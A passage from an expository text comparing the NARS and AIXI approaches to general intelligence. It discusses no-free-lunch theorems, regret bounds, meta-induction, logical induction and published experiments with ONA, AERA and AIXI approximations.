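Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts Wang's definition as one among many, but not as the only one. He also finds that it can't stand alone, since "insufficient knowledge and resources" only becomes clear after two and a half pages of explanation. The dispute with Legg and Hutter supports this second point, because their argument that the condition is superfluous works if "insufficient" means "finite" but not if it has Wang's intended meaning.

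In his article, Wang describes his definition and Legg and Hutter's as aiming at fundamentally different problems, and he says that no working definition of AI is the correct one. It seems fairest to treat the two designs the same way.

| | NARS | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | None about the environment in order to run; needs some stability to do well | The environment follows a computable law, which may involve chance |
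| Hypothesis space | Statements built from the terms in its experience; it adds some and forgets others | Every computable environment, all present from the start |
| Resources | Fixed memory, with time divided by priority | Unlimited |
| Goals | Many tasks, from users and from its own inferences, which may conflict | The highest expected total reward |
| Proved results | No theorem that it will succeed | Highest expected reward under its own prior; but Leike and Hutter showed that this depends on the choice of universal machine |

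## Guarantees that hold for every possible environment

The theorems about AIXI assume a computable environment, and Wang's case for adaptation depends on a fairly stable one. Without any such assumption, mathematicians can still prove useful results, but only about how a learner compares with other learners.

### No free lunch

Suppose a birdwatcher is about to see three ravens, each black or white, and is considering two ways of guessing their colours. In both, the first guess is black. After that, one way is to guess the colour of the previous raven, and the other is to guess the opposite colour.

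| Ravens | Correct with "same as last" | Correct with "opposite of last" | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, black, black | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| black, black, white | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| black, white, black | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| black, white, white | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| white, black, black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| white, black, white | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| white, white, black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| white, white, white | 2 | 0 | 2 |
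| Total | 12 | 12 | 16 |

Each method gets 12 of the 24 guesses right. Any other method that uses only the ravens already seen would also get 12, because after any given record, half of the possible sequences continue with black and half with white. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates them to the first half of Hume's dilemma. Any given algorithm does badly in some possible futures, so pure reasoning can't show that it will do well.

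The no free lunch result depends on counting every sequence equally. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, argues that this amounts to choosing a prior that is unfavourable to induction. Wolpert had pointed out that the same result follows from averaging evenly over all possible priors. Schurz answers that this average is equivalent to the same prior, which seems right, since it treats all sequences alike. But anyone who prefers a prior that favours orderly sequences has to defend that choice, which raises Hume's question again.

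Whether all methods tie also depends on how predictions are scored. Suppose the birdwatcher gives a probability $p$ of black and loses the distance between $p$ and the outcome. The loss is $1-p$ for a black raven and $p$ for a white one. These add up to 1 whatever $p$ is, so all methods still tie on average. They don't tie if the loss is the squared distance. A birdwatcher who always says 0.5 then loses 0.25 per raven, while one who always makes a definite guess loses 0.5 on average. Even then, no method does better on average than always saying 0.5, which involves no learning.

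### The same result for agents

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a version for agents whose actions affect what happens next. His environments are machines with a finite number of states. For every state and action, a table gives the next state, an observation and a reward. He includes only machines that never return to an earlier state, and gives equal weight to all those of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards.

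To see why, suppose a walker on a trail never passes the same fork twice. For every trail with berries down the left path at some fork, another trail is identical except that it lacks those berries. The walker behaves the same way on both until reaching that fork, and can't return to use what they learned there. Every way of choosing paths therefore finds the same total number of berries across all possible trails.

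The ban on repeated states is less restrictive than it sounds, because a state covers everything in the environment. A world with a clock that never resets meets the condition even if everything else in it repeats. Hibbard argues that the physical universe also meets it, because of the second law of thermodynamics. Combining the ban with equal weights rules out learning, because it makes the reward in one state independent of the rewards in all the others.

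He concludes that a useful measure of intelligence must favour environments in which the past is a guide to the future. He suggests using programs in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, so that similar situations tend to have similar results. He chose this regularity assumption to resemble the world people live in.

### Choosing the competition

If a method makes definite guesses, it is wrong every time on the sequence in which each raven has the colour it didn't guess. A forecaster who always says 0.5 avoids this and loses exactly half a point per raven. No method can guarantee a smaller loss on every sequence, so any stronger guarantee without assumptions has to be a relative one that limits the learner's regret against some comparison class.

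The class can't contain every possible method. If it did, it would include a fixed list of guesses, such as "black, white, white, black" and so on, that happens to match every colour that turns up. A small regret against that class would mean predicting almost perfectly in every world, which no method can do.

Much stronger guarantees are possible with a limited class. In prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning, a learner receives predictions from $N$ experts before making its own. An expert can be a person, a fixed rule or an entire AI system, and some may be useless or even malicious.

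1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, collect the experts' predictions, which are numbers from 0 (certainly white) to 1 (certainly black), and predict their weighted average.
3. When the raven appears, work out each expert's loss, the distance between its prediction and the outcome.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\times\,\text{loss}}$ and go on to the next round.

The number $\eta$ sets how quickly experts lose influence. For $T$ rounds a good choice is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$. On every possible sequence, the learner's total loss $L$ and the best expert's total loss $L^*$ then satisfy

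$$L-L^*\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\,\ln N}.$$

The proof tracks the total weight. It starts at $N$, and at the end it is at least the best expert's own weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. When the learner loses a lot in some round, the experts with most of the weight must have lost a lot too, so the total shrinks. More exactly, in a round where the learner loses $\ell$, the total falls to at most $e^{-\eta\ell+\eta^2/8}$ times its previous value. Putting these facts together gives

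$$L-L^*\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8},$$

and the choice of $\eta$ above makes the right-hand side as small as possible. The argument resembles the one from dominance for Solomonoff prediction, and doesn't mention where the ravens come from. They could even come from an opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the colour.

With 10 experts and 10,000 ravens, $\eta$ is about 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107. If the best expert loses 1,000 points, the learner loses at most about 1,107, which is about 0.01 points per raven more than the best expert. An expert 100 points behind the leader has about a seventieth of the leader's weight. With 1,000 experts, the regret bound rises only to about 186.

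Schurz points out that copying whichever expert has done best so far does not give this protection. Suppose one expert always says black, another always says white, and the copier follows the first when they are tied. If the ravens alternate, starting with white, the copier is wrong every time, although each expert is right half the time. The weighted average stays close to 0.5 and loses about half a point per raven.

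These guarantees are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. In the table of three ravens, someone who could pick the better of the two methods after seeing each sequence would get 16 guesses right in total, but no method chosen in advance can get more than 12. So a learner must fall behind the better method by half a guess on average. A regret bound limits how far it can fall behind on any one sequence.

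### Poor experts and lasting consequences

The algorithm learns which experts give good advice but can't produce good advice itself, so if all ten experts do no better than coin flips, the best may lose 5,000 points in 10,000 rounds, and the bound allows the learner to lose 5,107.

The bound also compares the learner with a single expert over the whole series. If one expert is perfect in the forest and another is perfect on the island, each may do badly overall. A designer can cover this case by adding strategies that switch between experts to the class. With ten experts and at most one switch, there are about 900,000 strategies, and the bound rises to only about 262. Allowing a switch in every round makes the class too large again.

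Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds arises here. An expert who projects "green" and one who projects "grue" have identical records until 2030, so if they started with equal weights, they still have equal weights. With no other experts, the learner would give a probability of one half that the first emerald observed in 2030 is green. It would soon follow whichever expert proved right, but the regret bound gives no reason to expect one colour over the other beforehand.

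A more serious problem arises when the learner's actions affect the outcomes. The bound compares the learner's score with the score each expert would have had on the sequence of outcomes that actually occurred, which is often the wrong comparison if the learner helped to produce that sequence. Suppose one expert advises a birdwatcher to approach a nesting colony quietly and another advises bringing a dog. The birdwatcher brings the dog on the first day, and the birds leave for good. Both experts score zero from then on, whatever they advise, so the measured regret is one day's sightings. A birdwatcher who had followed the first expert from the start would have seen birds all year.

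### Schurz's defence of induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses regret bounds to repair Reichenbach's argument that induction will work if anything does. Schurz applies induction to methods of prediction rather than to events, as Reichenbach did, and calls this meta-induction. His preferred strategy averages the available methods' predictions, giving more weight to methods with better records.

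The argument has two steps. First, mathematics shows that in any world, meta-induction does as well in the long run as the best method available to it, with only a limited shortfall along the way. Second, experience shows that ordinary induction from past events has done better than its rivals, such as astrology. So the meta-inductivist has a reason to favour ordinary induction, and Schurz argues that this reason is not circular, because the first step doesn't rely on experience.

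This improves on Reichenbach because it covers the short run as well as the limit, and it handles a successful soothsayer by including the soothsayer among the methods. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't undermine it. Schurz notes that a uniform prior over infinite sequences gives zero probability to the set of worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run. But there are infinitely many such worlds, and they are the ones in which intelligent prediction can succeed. He adds that meta-induction still protects against heavy losses in worlds without usable patterns.

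Critics have focused on the second step. The theorem supports following the weighted average, which is not the same as following ordinary induction. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg argues that the theorem at most justifies using ordinary induction for the next prediction, and only if induction's record is so good that it has nearly all the weight. If astrology started to do better tomorrow, the meta-inductivist would begin shifting weight to it. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) responds with a new meta-inductive method meant to support general conclusions as well as single predictions.

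Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, objects to how the justification passes from one level to the other. She argues that it requires the two strategies to approximate each other in a way she considers untenable. Schurz (2023) replies that her condition is indeed too strong to be plausible, but that a much weaker one is enough.

### Whose track record?

Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, is inclined to accept that meta-induction is optimal but questions the records it uses. The optimality theorem describes a learner who witnesses every result and remembers it correctly. People must rely on testimony for most of the past, and some of that testimony favours oracles and prophets.

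One of Schurz's examples is King Croesus, who, according to Herodotus, tested several oracles before going to war. On the hundredth day after leaving, his messengers asked each oracle what the king was doing. The priestess at Delphi correctly described a tortoise and lamb boiling in a bronze cauldron, so Croesus trusted Delphi's advice about Persia. If the story is true, he was using meta-induction. Calling the story probably false because oracles don't work relies on the uniformity of nature, which Schurz set out not to assume.

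Pitts also observes that nobody relies on prophecy all the time. The realistic rival to induction is a method that agrees with it almost always and makes a few exceptions. The regret bound is too coarse to separate such a rival from induction. Suppose an eleventh expert copies the best of the ten in all but two of the 10,000 rounds, and in those two it is right and the best expert is wrong. It finishes two points ahead, with about 9% more weight. The learner can ignore both exceptions and still satisfy a bound of more than 100 points, even if those were the two predictions that mattered most.

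Schurz replies by setting standards for testimony. It should concern something that others can reproduce, or come from many independent witnesses, and he knows of no religious testimony that qualifies. Pitts objects that these standards don't follow from the theorem and seem almost designed to exclude events that happen only once. The standards are sensible, but we trust independent witnesses partly because of our experience of how witnesses behave, so the argument relies on ordinary induction earlier than Schurz would like. The objection doesn't affect the theorem itself, because the theorem concerns a learner with an accurate record.

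### One small guarantee for NARS

Nobody appears to have published a convergence theorem or a regret bound for NARS, but a known bound applies directly in one very simple case. The argument and calculations here are not Wang's.

Take a single statement, "ravens are black", and let each sighting count as one unit of evidence. With $k=1$, the expectation that the next raven will be black is

$$e=\frac{w^++\frac12}{w+1}.$$

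Information theorists know this formula as the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. It has a worst-case bound that doesn't depend on believing the matching Beta prior. On every sequence of $n$ black and white ravens, its log loss exceeds that of the best fixed frequency by at most

$$\tfrac12\log_2 n+1\ \text{bits}.$$

The best fixed frequency is the single probability of black that would have done best in hindsight. For 1,000 ravens, the excess is at most about 6 bits, or 0.006 bits per raven. With $k=2$, it could be as much as 10 bits.

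This bound needs no assumption about ravens, but it compares NARS only with predictors that use a fixed frequency, a very weak class. After 100 black ravens in the forest, NARS has lost 4.1 bits and the best fixed frequency, which is 1, has lost nothing. After another 100 ravens on the island, all white, NARS has lost about 204 bits in total. The best fixed frequency is now one half, which has lost 200, so the bound still holds. But a predictor that learned nothing and always gave each colour a probability of one half would also have lost 200, and one that predicted the change of colour on the island would have lost none.

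The usual input confidence of 0.9 also changes the figures, because each sighting then counts as nine units of evidence. NARS's expectation moves much faster, reaching 0.95 after a single black raven. On an even mix of 1,000 black and white ravens, NARS would lose about 8 bits more than the best fixed frequency, compared with about 5 bits when each sighting counts as one unit.

### Why the guarantee doesn't spread

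Most of NARS's beliefs come from chains of inference rather than direct counts. Suppose it deduces that geese swim from two premises, each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. The conclusion counts as about 4.3 units of positive evidence before the system has observed any geese. If it then sees 1,000 geese, none of which swim, and counts each as one unit, it loses about 43 bits instead of 6. Direct observation eventually corrects this mistake, but NARS never tests many of its derived beliefs by direct observation, so the theorem does not apply to them.

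Forgetting also removes the guarantee, because the formula uses the full count. A system that lost its count after every ten ravens would start again at one half each time. Over 1,000 black ravens, it would lose about 250 bits, while a system with a complete record would lose just under 6. Forgetting can also help, as it would on the island, but the benefit depends on how the environment changes. Even if NARS forgets nothing, it may not have time to consult the relevant belief, or may prefer another with higher confidence.

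A system that chooses actions also faces the difficulty of the nesting colony. NARS can predict the colours of forest ravens with very little regret and never learn that going to the island would have been better. Its expectation for each action may accurately summarise what followed that action before, but the bound doesn't cover actions it hasn't tried or the lasting effects of those it has.

A designer who wanted a broader guarantee could treat NARS as one of ten experts and use the weighting algorithm to combine their predictions. Over 10,000 predictions, the combination would finish at most 107 points behind any of the ten, however NARS worked internally. This would suit a fixed task such as forecasting, where every expert answers on time and someone scores every answer. It would suit an open-ended system less well, because users can ask NARS anything at any moment and may never tell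 it whether the answer was right. The guarantee would also cover only the combined predictions, not NARS's own reasoning.

### Logical induction

A computable learner can have a proved guarantee against a far richer class of rivals. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents one. Its subject is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove or refute. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it requires every provable statement to have a probability of 1 from the start.

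"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.5 is a price of 50 cents. A slow process of deduction publishes more theorems every day, and traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. Each trader follows a strategy that a computer can work out on day $n$ in a time that grows no faster than some power of $n$.

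A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, make a guaranteed profit of 50 cents on each new share. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. This is weaker than the traditional ban on Dutch books, which rules out exploitation even by bookmakers with unlimited time to think.

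Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner can meet this criterion for any computable process of deduction. Their algorithm combines the efficient traders into one giant trader, including more of them each day, with a limited budget for each. It then looks for prices at which the giant trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true, so its total gains stay below a dollar. Such prices always exist if the trades vary smoothly with the prices. Without this condition, no suitable price would exist for a statement such as "my price is below 50 cents", because traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other.

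Many other good properties follow from the criterion:

- Each probability settles down in the long run. If one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The limiting probabilities are coherent.
- The reasoner learns patterns ahead of the proofs. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. After enough cases, the reasoner will confidently expect one of those outputs for each new input, long before the program finishes running.
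- If the digits of π look random to every efficient method, the reasoner comes to give a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being 7.

In the unexplored island example, NARS would overpay for three tickets, one per colour, but a logical inductor can't keep making that kind of mistake once the pattern is easy to spot.

A logical inductor can also learn from observations if they are added as axioms that the existing axioms neither prove nor disprove. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as universal empirical induction, given enough computing time. In the limit, the inductor's beliefs dominate those of a Solomonoff-style mixture.

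A reasoner of this kind cannot become certain of every true generalisation as it checks more instances. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both do this and be coherent in the limit. So even with unlimited time, the reasoner may never become certain that a rule holds for every number, even when it does.

The guarantee covers only efficient traders, and most of it concerns the long run. The theorems set no useful limit on how long the reasoner may take to learn a given pattern, and until then its probabilities can be badly wrong. The algorithm also finds its prices by brute force. To check one set of prices for 100 statements, it may have to go through $2^{100}$ combinations of true and false, and there may be a vast number of sets to check. The paper calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

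A logical inductor would not satisfy AIKR either, because it needs more computing power every day. It also does not decide which questions to spend time on, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as a drawback. NARS makes that decision at every step, but no theorem limits how bad its choices can be.

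## Experiments with NARS, AERA and approximations of AIXI

No theorem shows how well NARS chooses, so the main way to find out is to run it. Most published tests run ONA, the version built for practical, real-time use, on small tasks such as simple video games, grid worlds and the conditioning experiments that psychologists run on animals. Researchers have also run AERA and an approximation of AIXI, though on different tasks.

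### How ONA learns what to do

*DriftScript* gives a very simple example, using an engine derived from ONA. A short program inputs the same sequence of three events twice: the system sees food, it grabs, and it has food. The program then inputs the first event again and sets the goal of having food. After two examples the system has formed the rule "seeing food and then grabbing leads to having food", so it grabs.

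*Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022) explains the mechanism in ONA, which Patrick Hammer developed. ONA keeps a short list of recent events. When an outcome arrives, the induction rule counts it as evidence for rules that link it to earlier events and actions on the list. The confidence shrinks by a constant factor for each unit of time between the event and the outcome, so a grab just before the food arrived gets more credit than an earlier one. This discount depends on the time between the two events, not on how long ago they happened, so very old evidence still counts in full.

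Negative evidence is harder to collect, because an outcome that doesn't occur is not an event. ONA handles this by adding a little negative evidence to a rule as soon as its condition and action have both occurred. If the outcome then follows, the positive evidence outweighs the negative evidence.

To pursue a goal, ONA compares the rules that lead to it and takes the action with the highest expectation, if that expectation exceeds a set threshold. If no action qualifies, ONA turns the conditions of those rules into subgoals and looks for ways to reach them. It also sometimes acts at random, which its developers call motor babbling, because otherwise it would never try anything for the first time. ONA babbles less as it becomes more confident that it can reach the goal.

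### Space Invaders and Pong

Hammer compared ONA with Q-learning, an old and simple method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A Q-learner keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a state $s$ and an action $a$. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the future reward from taking that action in that state. After each step, the learner adjusts the entry using the reward $r$ and the new state $s'$:

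$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Hammer's version also passes some credit back to earlier actions. Both learners received the same observations, and each ran ten times on every task, for 10,000 steps per run.

| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
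|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a "stop" action | share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without "stop" | share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot collecting food on a grid | items collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large difference is in the first version of Pong, where "left" and "right" set the bat moving until the player chooses "stop". The Q-learner never learned to use "stop", while ONA learned it in seven of its ten runs. Hammer attributes this to Q-learning's reliance on the Markov property, the assumption that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. ONA doesn't rely on this assumption, which failed here because the learners could see where the ball was relative to the bat but not whether the bat was already moving.

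That is plausible, but the settings may have contributed. Hammer set $\gamma$ to 0.1, so a reward three steps later counted for a thousandth of an immediate one. Q-learning with a higher $\gamma$ might have narrowed the gap. The robot result is best treated as a tie, because Hammer describes Q-learning as slightly ahead at the end of the learning curves, while the table of scores puts ONA ahead.

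### Cliffs, taxis and slippery ice

*Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnússon, 2023) reports a broader comparison on seven tasks from a standard collection, with ten runs of 100,000 steps for each learner. Four of the tasks involve crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, on a grid of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 squares with either firm or slippery ice. On slippery ice the agent moves in the direction it chose only a third of the time, and otherwise slides to one side. The other tasks are walking along a cliff, driving a taxi and playing Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes.

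Q-learning did better on the cliff-walking, taxi and Flappy Bird tasks, and ONA did better on the frozen-lake tasks. When the ice was slippery, ONA learned to cross the lake, but Q-learning never did so reliably.

The Q-learner sometimes had more information than ONA. It received every reward and penalty, while ONA received a signal only when it completed the task. In the cliff task, the Q-learner lost 100 points for each fall, but ONA received no signal for falling. In the lake tasks, the only reward is for reaching the other side, so both learners had the same information. These were the tasks where ONA did better.

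In Flappy Bird, the Q-learner had the disadvantage instead, but it still won. ONA received two numbers, the distance to the next pipe and the height of the gap relative to the bird. The Q-learner received only the sum of their absolute values, so it couldn't tell whether the gap was above or below the bird.

The result on slippery ice is the most interesting, because Q-learning has a convergence theorem and NARS doesn't. Q-learning converges on the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state, but when outcomes are random, the usual proof also requires the learning rate to shrink over time. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon kept it fixed at 0.7 because that value worked best on average across all the tasks. With that rate, the last three outcomes make up 97% of an estimate. This does little harm on firm ice, but on slippery ice two or three unlucky slides can make a good move look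 worthless.

ONA adds up all its evidence, so a few slides matter less and less. The experiment therefore supports theinference that averaging over a long record works better than relying on the last few outcomes in a noisy but stable environment. It does not support a general advantage for reasoning over reinforcement learning. A Q-learner with a lower learning rate might have done as well. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon accept that tuning the Q-learner might help, but they count it in ONA's favour that its default settings worked.

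They also picked a random action whenever ONA recommended none, so some of ONA's exploration came from outside the system. Hammer had instead given the Q-learner an extra option of doing nothing.

### Reversing the controls

An environment that stays the same doesn't test adaptation very hard. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) changed the rules twice. Each learner had to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Once it had kept the pole up for an average of 195 steps over 100 consecutive attempts, they swapped the controls, so that "left" pushed the cart right. When it reached the same standard again, they switched the controls back.

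They tested ONA and four reinforcement learners: a Q-learner, a Q-learner that uses neural networks, and two methods that adjust a policy directly, policy gradient and actor-critic. All five did far worse immediately after the first swap. According to the paper's abstract, only ONA performed about as well after the controls returned to normal as it had at the start. But according to the discussion section, both Q-learners reached the required standard faster after each swap than before it. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a learner that reaches the standard is balancing the pole as well as it did before.

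The comparison was also uneven. ONA had five runs, the actor-critic method had ten and the others had 30. ONA and the Q-learner need the cart's position, speed and so on divided into ranges, and the researchers gave ONA 256 possible situations and the Q-learner 2,592. They set ONA's ranges closely around the upright position, which is critical for balance, and gave it a third action that applied no force. Hammer made a similar complaint about the different inputs in an earlier cart-pole comparison, even though it used his own system.

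A further test supports the idea that experience can hinder a learner. Eberding and colleagues trained the actor-critic learner for 250 attempts, reversed the controls for between 250 and 1,000 attempts, and then restored them. The longer the reversal lasted, the worse the learner did afterwards. In another test, they added a signal indicating whether the controls were reversed. This helped ONA, the neural Q-learner and the actor-critic method, but the other two never reached the standard.

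### Conditioning ONA like a laboratory animal

Johansson (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, tested a reversal more directly, with three tasks modelled on animal learning experiments. In the simplest, ONA saw two symbols side by side and had to choose the side with a particular one. It trained in blocks of 12 trials, with feedback after each choice on whether it was correct. ONA got every trial right from the second block onwards, even after the feedback stopped.

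In the second task, the rule changed halfway through, so that ONA had to choose the other symbol.

| Phase | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | no | under 25% correct |
| First rule, four blocks | yes | 100% after two blocks |
| Test of the first rule | no | 100% |
| Reversed rule, four blocks | yes | 75% in the last block |
| Test of the reversed rule | no | 91.7% |

So ONA adapted, but learning the reversed rule took longer than learning the original one. The arithmetic of revision helps explain why. In the paper's example, ONA believes that going left will succeed when the first symbol is on the left, with a truth value of ⟨0.98, 0.41⟩. One failure provides evidence of ⟨0, 0.19⟩, and pooling the two gives ⟨0.74, 0.48⟩. The expectation falls from 0.70 to about 0.6. At that rate, a third failure would bring it below one half.

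A belief with more evidence behind it would take longer to overturn, which is the same problem as with the island's white ravens. By the end of training on the simplest task, ONA's average confidence in the correct rules was 0.82, which corresponds to about 4.6 units of evidence. It would take about 20 failures of the same size to bring the expectation of such a belief below one half, although a new rule could overtake it sooner.

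In the third task, the correct choice depended on a third symbol. After one successful trial, ONA forms the full rule with a confidence of 0.15 and two simpler rules, which leave out part of the situation, with confidences of 0.16 and 0.21. It therefore acts on a simpler rule first and makes mistakes until negative evidence weakens that rule. After six blocks of training, ONA got every test trial right.

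These experiments tested only ONA, and the results seem to come from single runs (91.7% is 22 correct out of 24). The reinforcement learners in the cart-pole study might well have mastered such small tasks too. The experiments do show that a few of ONA's rules are enough for this kind of learning, since Johansson had switched off all its reasoning about categories.

### Matching colours it had never seen

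A learner that relies on a table of situations has no basis for acting in a new one. Johansson and Hammer (2026), in *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, review an experiment that tested whether ONA could handle new situations. ONA had to look at a sample colour and pick the matching colour from two options. It trained only on green and blue, but in the final test it matched red and yellow perfectly without any feedback on them.

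ONA could do this because its logic can replace a particular term with a variable. From its successes with green and blue, it formed a rule that amounts to "if the sample and the left-hand option have the same colour, whatever it is, choosing the left-hand option reaches the goal". Ordinary table-based Q-learning cannot express such a rule.

The researchers had made the task easier, though, by encoding each scene so that the same colour term appeared in both places and by giving ONA a ready-made action for declaring a match. ONA still had to discover that sameness was what mattered. In later experiments in the series, it worked out relations it had not learned directly, for example that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.

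The review goes beyond the original evidence in one claim, that ONA handled unseen combinations in the earlier task with three symbols. *Machine Psychology* describes a test that used only the combinations from training.

### Fifteen hundred statements about a shop

In *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021), Latapie, Kilic and colleagues, including Wang and Thórisson, gave NARS far more statements at a time than the three or four ONA received in the conditioning tasks. Conventional image software divided a camera's picture of shop shelves into rectangles. NARS had to use the researchers' four rules to decide which rectangles were products, which were shelves and which were something else. One rule was that a rectangle aligned with a shelf can also be a shelf.

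One scene contained 152 rectangles, and describing them took 1,478 Narsese statements, many of which conflicted. NARS performed poorly with so much input, averaging 46% accuracy over ten tests in four settings. Labelling every rectangle a product would have been 70% accurate, because 107 of the 152 were products.

The researchers then added a separate program that divided the scene into small overlapping regions and passed them to NARS one at a time. If NARS classified a rectangle differently in two regions, the program kept the answer with the higher frequency and confidence. Average accuracy rose to 95%, and no test fell below 88%.

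This counts against Wang's expectation that NARS will cope well as its memory grows. The priorities inside NARS are supposed to determine what it reasons about, but here they worked so badly that the system needed outside help with a single photograph. The same inference rules worked well once the selection was good, so the weakness seems to lie in how NARS allocates its attention.

### A benchmark that ONA cannot fail

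*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, which Wang wrote with Mina Gabriel, takes a different approach to scale by introducing a collection of 1,000 reasoning problems in English. Each problem gives some facts and rules, such as "anyone who loves drawings and values creativity is artistic", followed by a claim to label true, false or uncertain. The easy problems need one or two steps of reasoning, and the hardest need up to nine.

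Gabriel and Wang built the collection as follows:

1. They took problems from an existing set, which other researchers had generated with a language model and checked with a logic program. Each problem came with a translation into standard predicate logic.
2. A fixed program converted the logic into Narsese.
3. ONA read the statements, ran for 20 cycles and received the question.
4. If the answer had a frequency of at least 0.5, they counted it as "true". They counted 0.05 or less as "false", and anything in between, or no answer at all, as "uncertain".
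5. They kept the problem only if this label matched the correct one.

Because of the last step, the collection contains only problems that ONA gets right. The paper doesn't report how many problems failed the check, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well ONA reasons.

The labels are also rather crude. No answer counts as "uncertain", so ONA passes a problem with that label even if it has just run out of time. Confidence doesn't affect the label, so a frequency of 0.3 would count as "uncertain" even if it came from a thousand observations. The conversion into Narsese also changes some meanings. A rule like "ravens that leave the forest go to the island or the coast" becomes two rules, which together mean that the ravens go to both.

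In the full design, a language model would translate English into a form that ONA can run, and ONA would do the reasoning. The model that the researchers trained, a version of Microsoft's small language model Phi-2, instead reads the English and outputs a label directly, without using Narsese or ONA, so its results reflect only the language model's performance. The researchers describe these early results as encouraging but give no accuracy figures.

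The strict test they recommend would be more informative. A system would receive only the English, write its own Narsese program, and be scored on the answer NARS produced from it.

### AERA's small causal models

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, the other architecture that adopts AIKR. Its knowledge consists of a very large number of small models, each of which links a cause to an effect and can run as code.

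For example, one model might link "the hand is at position $p$ and receives a command to move by $d$" to "the hand is at position $p+d$". AERA can run this model forward to predict or backward to plan. If the hand is at 20 cm and receives a command to move by 10 cm, the model predicts that it will be at 30 cm. If the goal is to have the hand at 30 cm, the model produces the subgoal of issuing that command. The equations in a model must be linear, so AERA approximates more complicated relationships by applying several models in turn.

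The designers give AERA a small "seed" of initial goals and models. It builds new models when its existing ones fail to predict an event, and records whether each model's predictions come true. AERA runs reliable models more often and deletes models that fail too often or that it has not used for a long time.

AERA treats every prediction or subgoal as a separate job, and it always has more jobs than it has time to run. It ranks them by urgency and by how much they seem likely to help with its goals, runs the most valuable ones, and postpones or drops the rest. When it has more time, it also tries more speculative jobs, which gives it a chance to learn something new.

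This has much in common with NARS, and AERA's designers trace its way of representing knowledge to a non-axiomatic logic. But NAL has general rules for categories and properties as well as events, and it computes a frequency and a confidence for every conclusion. AERA deals mainly with what leads to what, and when. Each of its facts has a single likelihood and a time interval, and expires when the interval ends.

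AERA also handles change differently. Eberding and colleagues explain that AERA counts a model as "strong" once it has made enough successful predictions. If strong models suddenly fail, AERA treats this as a sign that the context has changed, not that the models were wrong. It sets them aside and brings them back if the old context returns. On the island of white ravens, such a system would set aside its belief in black ravens and restore it on returning to the forest, while the revision rule in NARS would pool the two sets of sightings. AERA's approach seems a better response to a sudden reversal, but the cart-pole study didn't include AERA and left that test for later.

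Nivel and colleagues explicitly assume that the environment is not random and that laws keep it stable long enough for patterns to recur. They prove nothing from this assumption and promise only a "best effort", so its role differs from that of computability in the theory of AIXI. It is closer to Wang's condition that the environment should be fairly stable.

In AERA's main demonstration, a prototype learned to take part in a spoken conversation, with gestures, by watching people hold one in real time. In the experiment, which the team described further in 2014, two people acted out a television interview about recycling, using about 100 words. The designers gave the system no grammar, but its seed included the general goals of the interviewer and the guest and a small list of the kinds of things involved. Learning to speak and point by observation alone was a striking result for a system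 of that time, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the seed, and there was no other learner for comparison.

### A version of AIXI that runs

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, the best-known approximation of AIXI. It replaces the two parts of AIXI that are impossible to carry out, the mixture over all programs and the search through every possible future.

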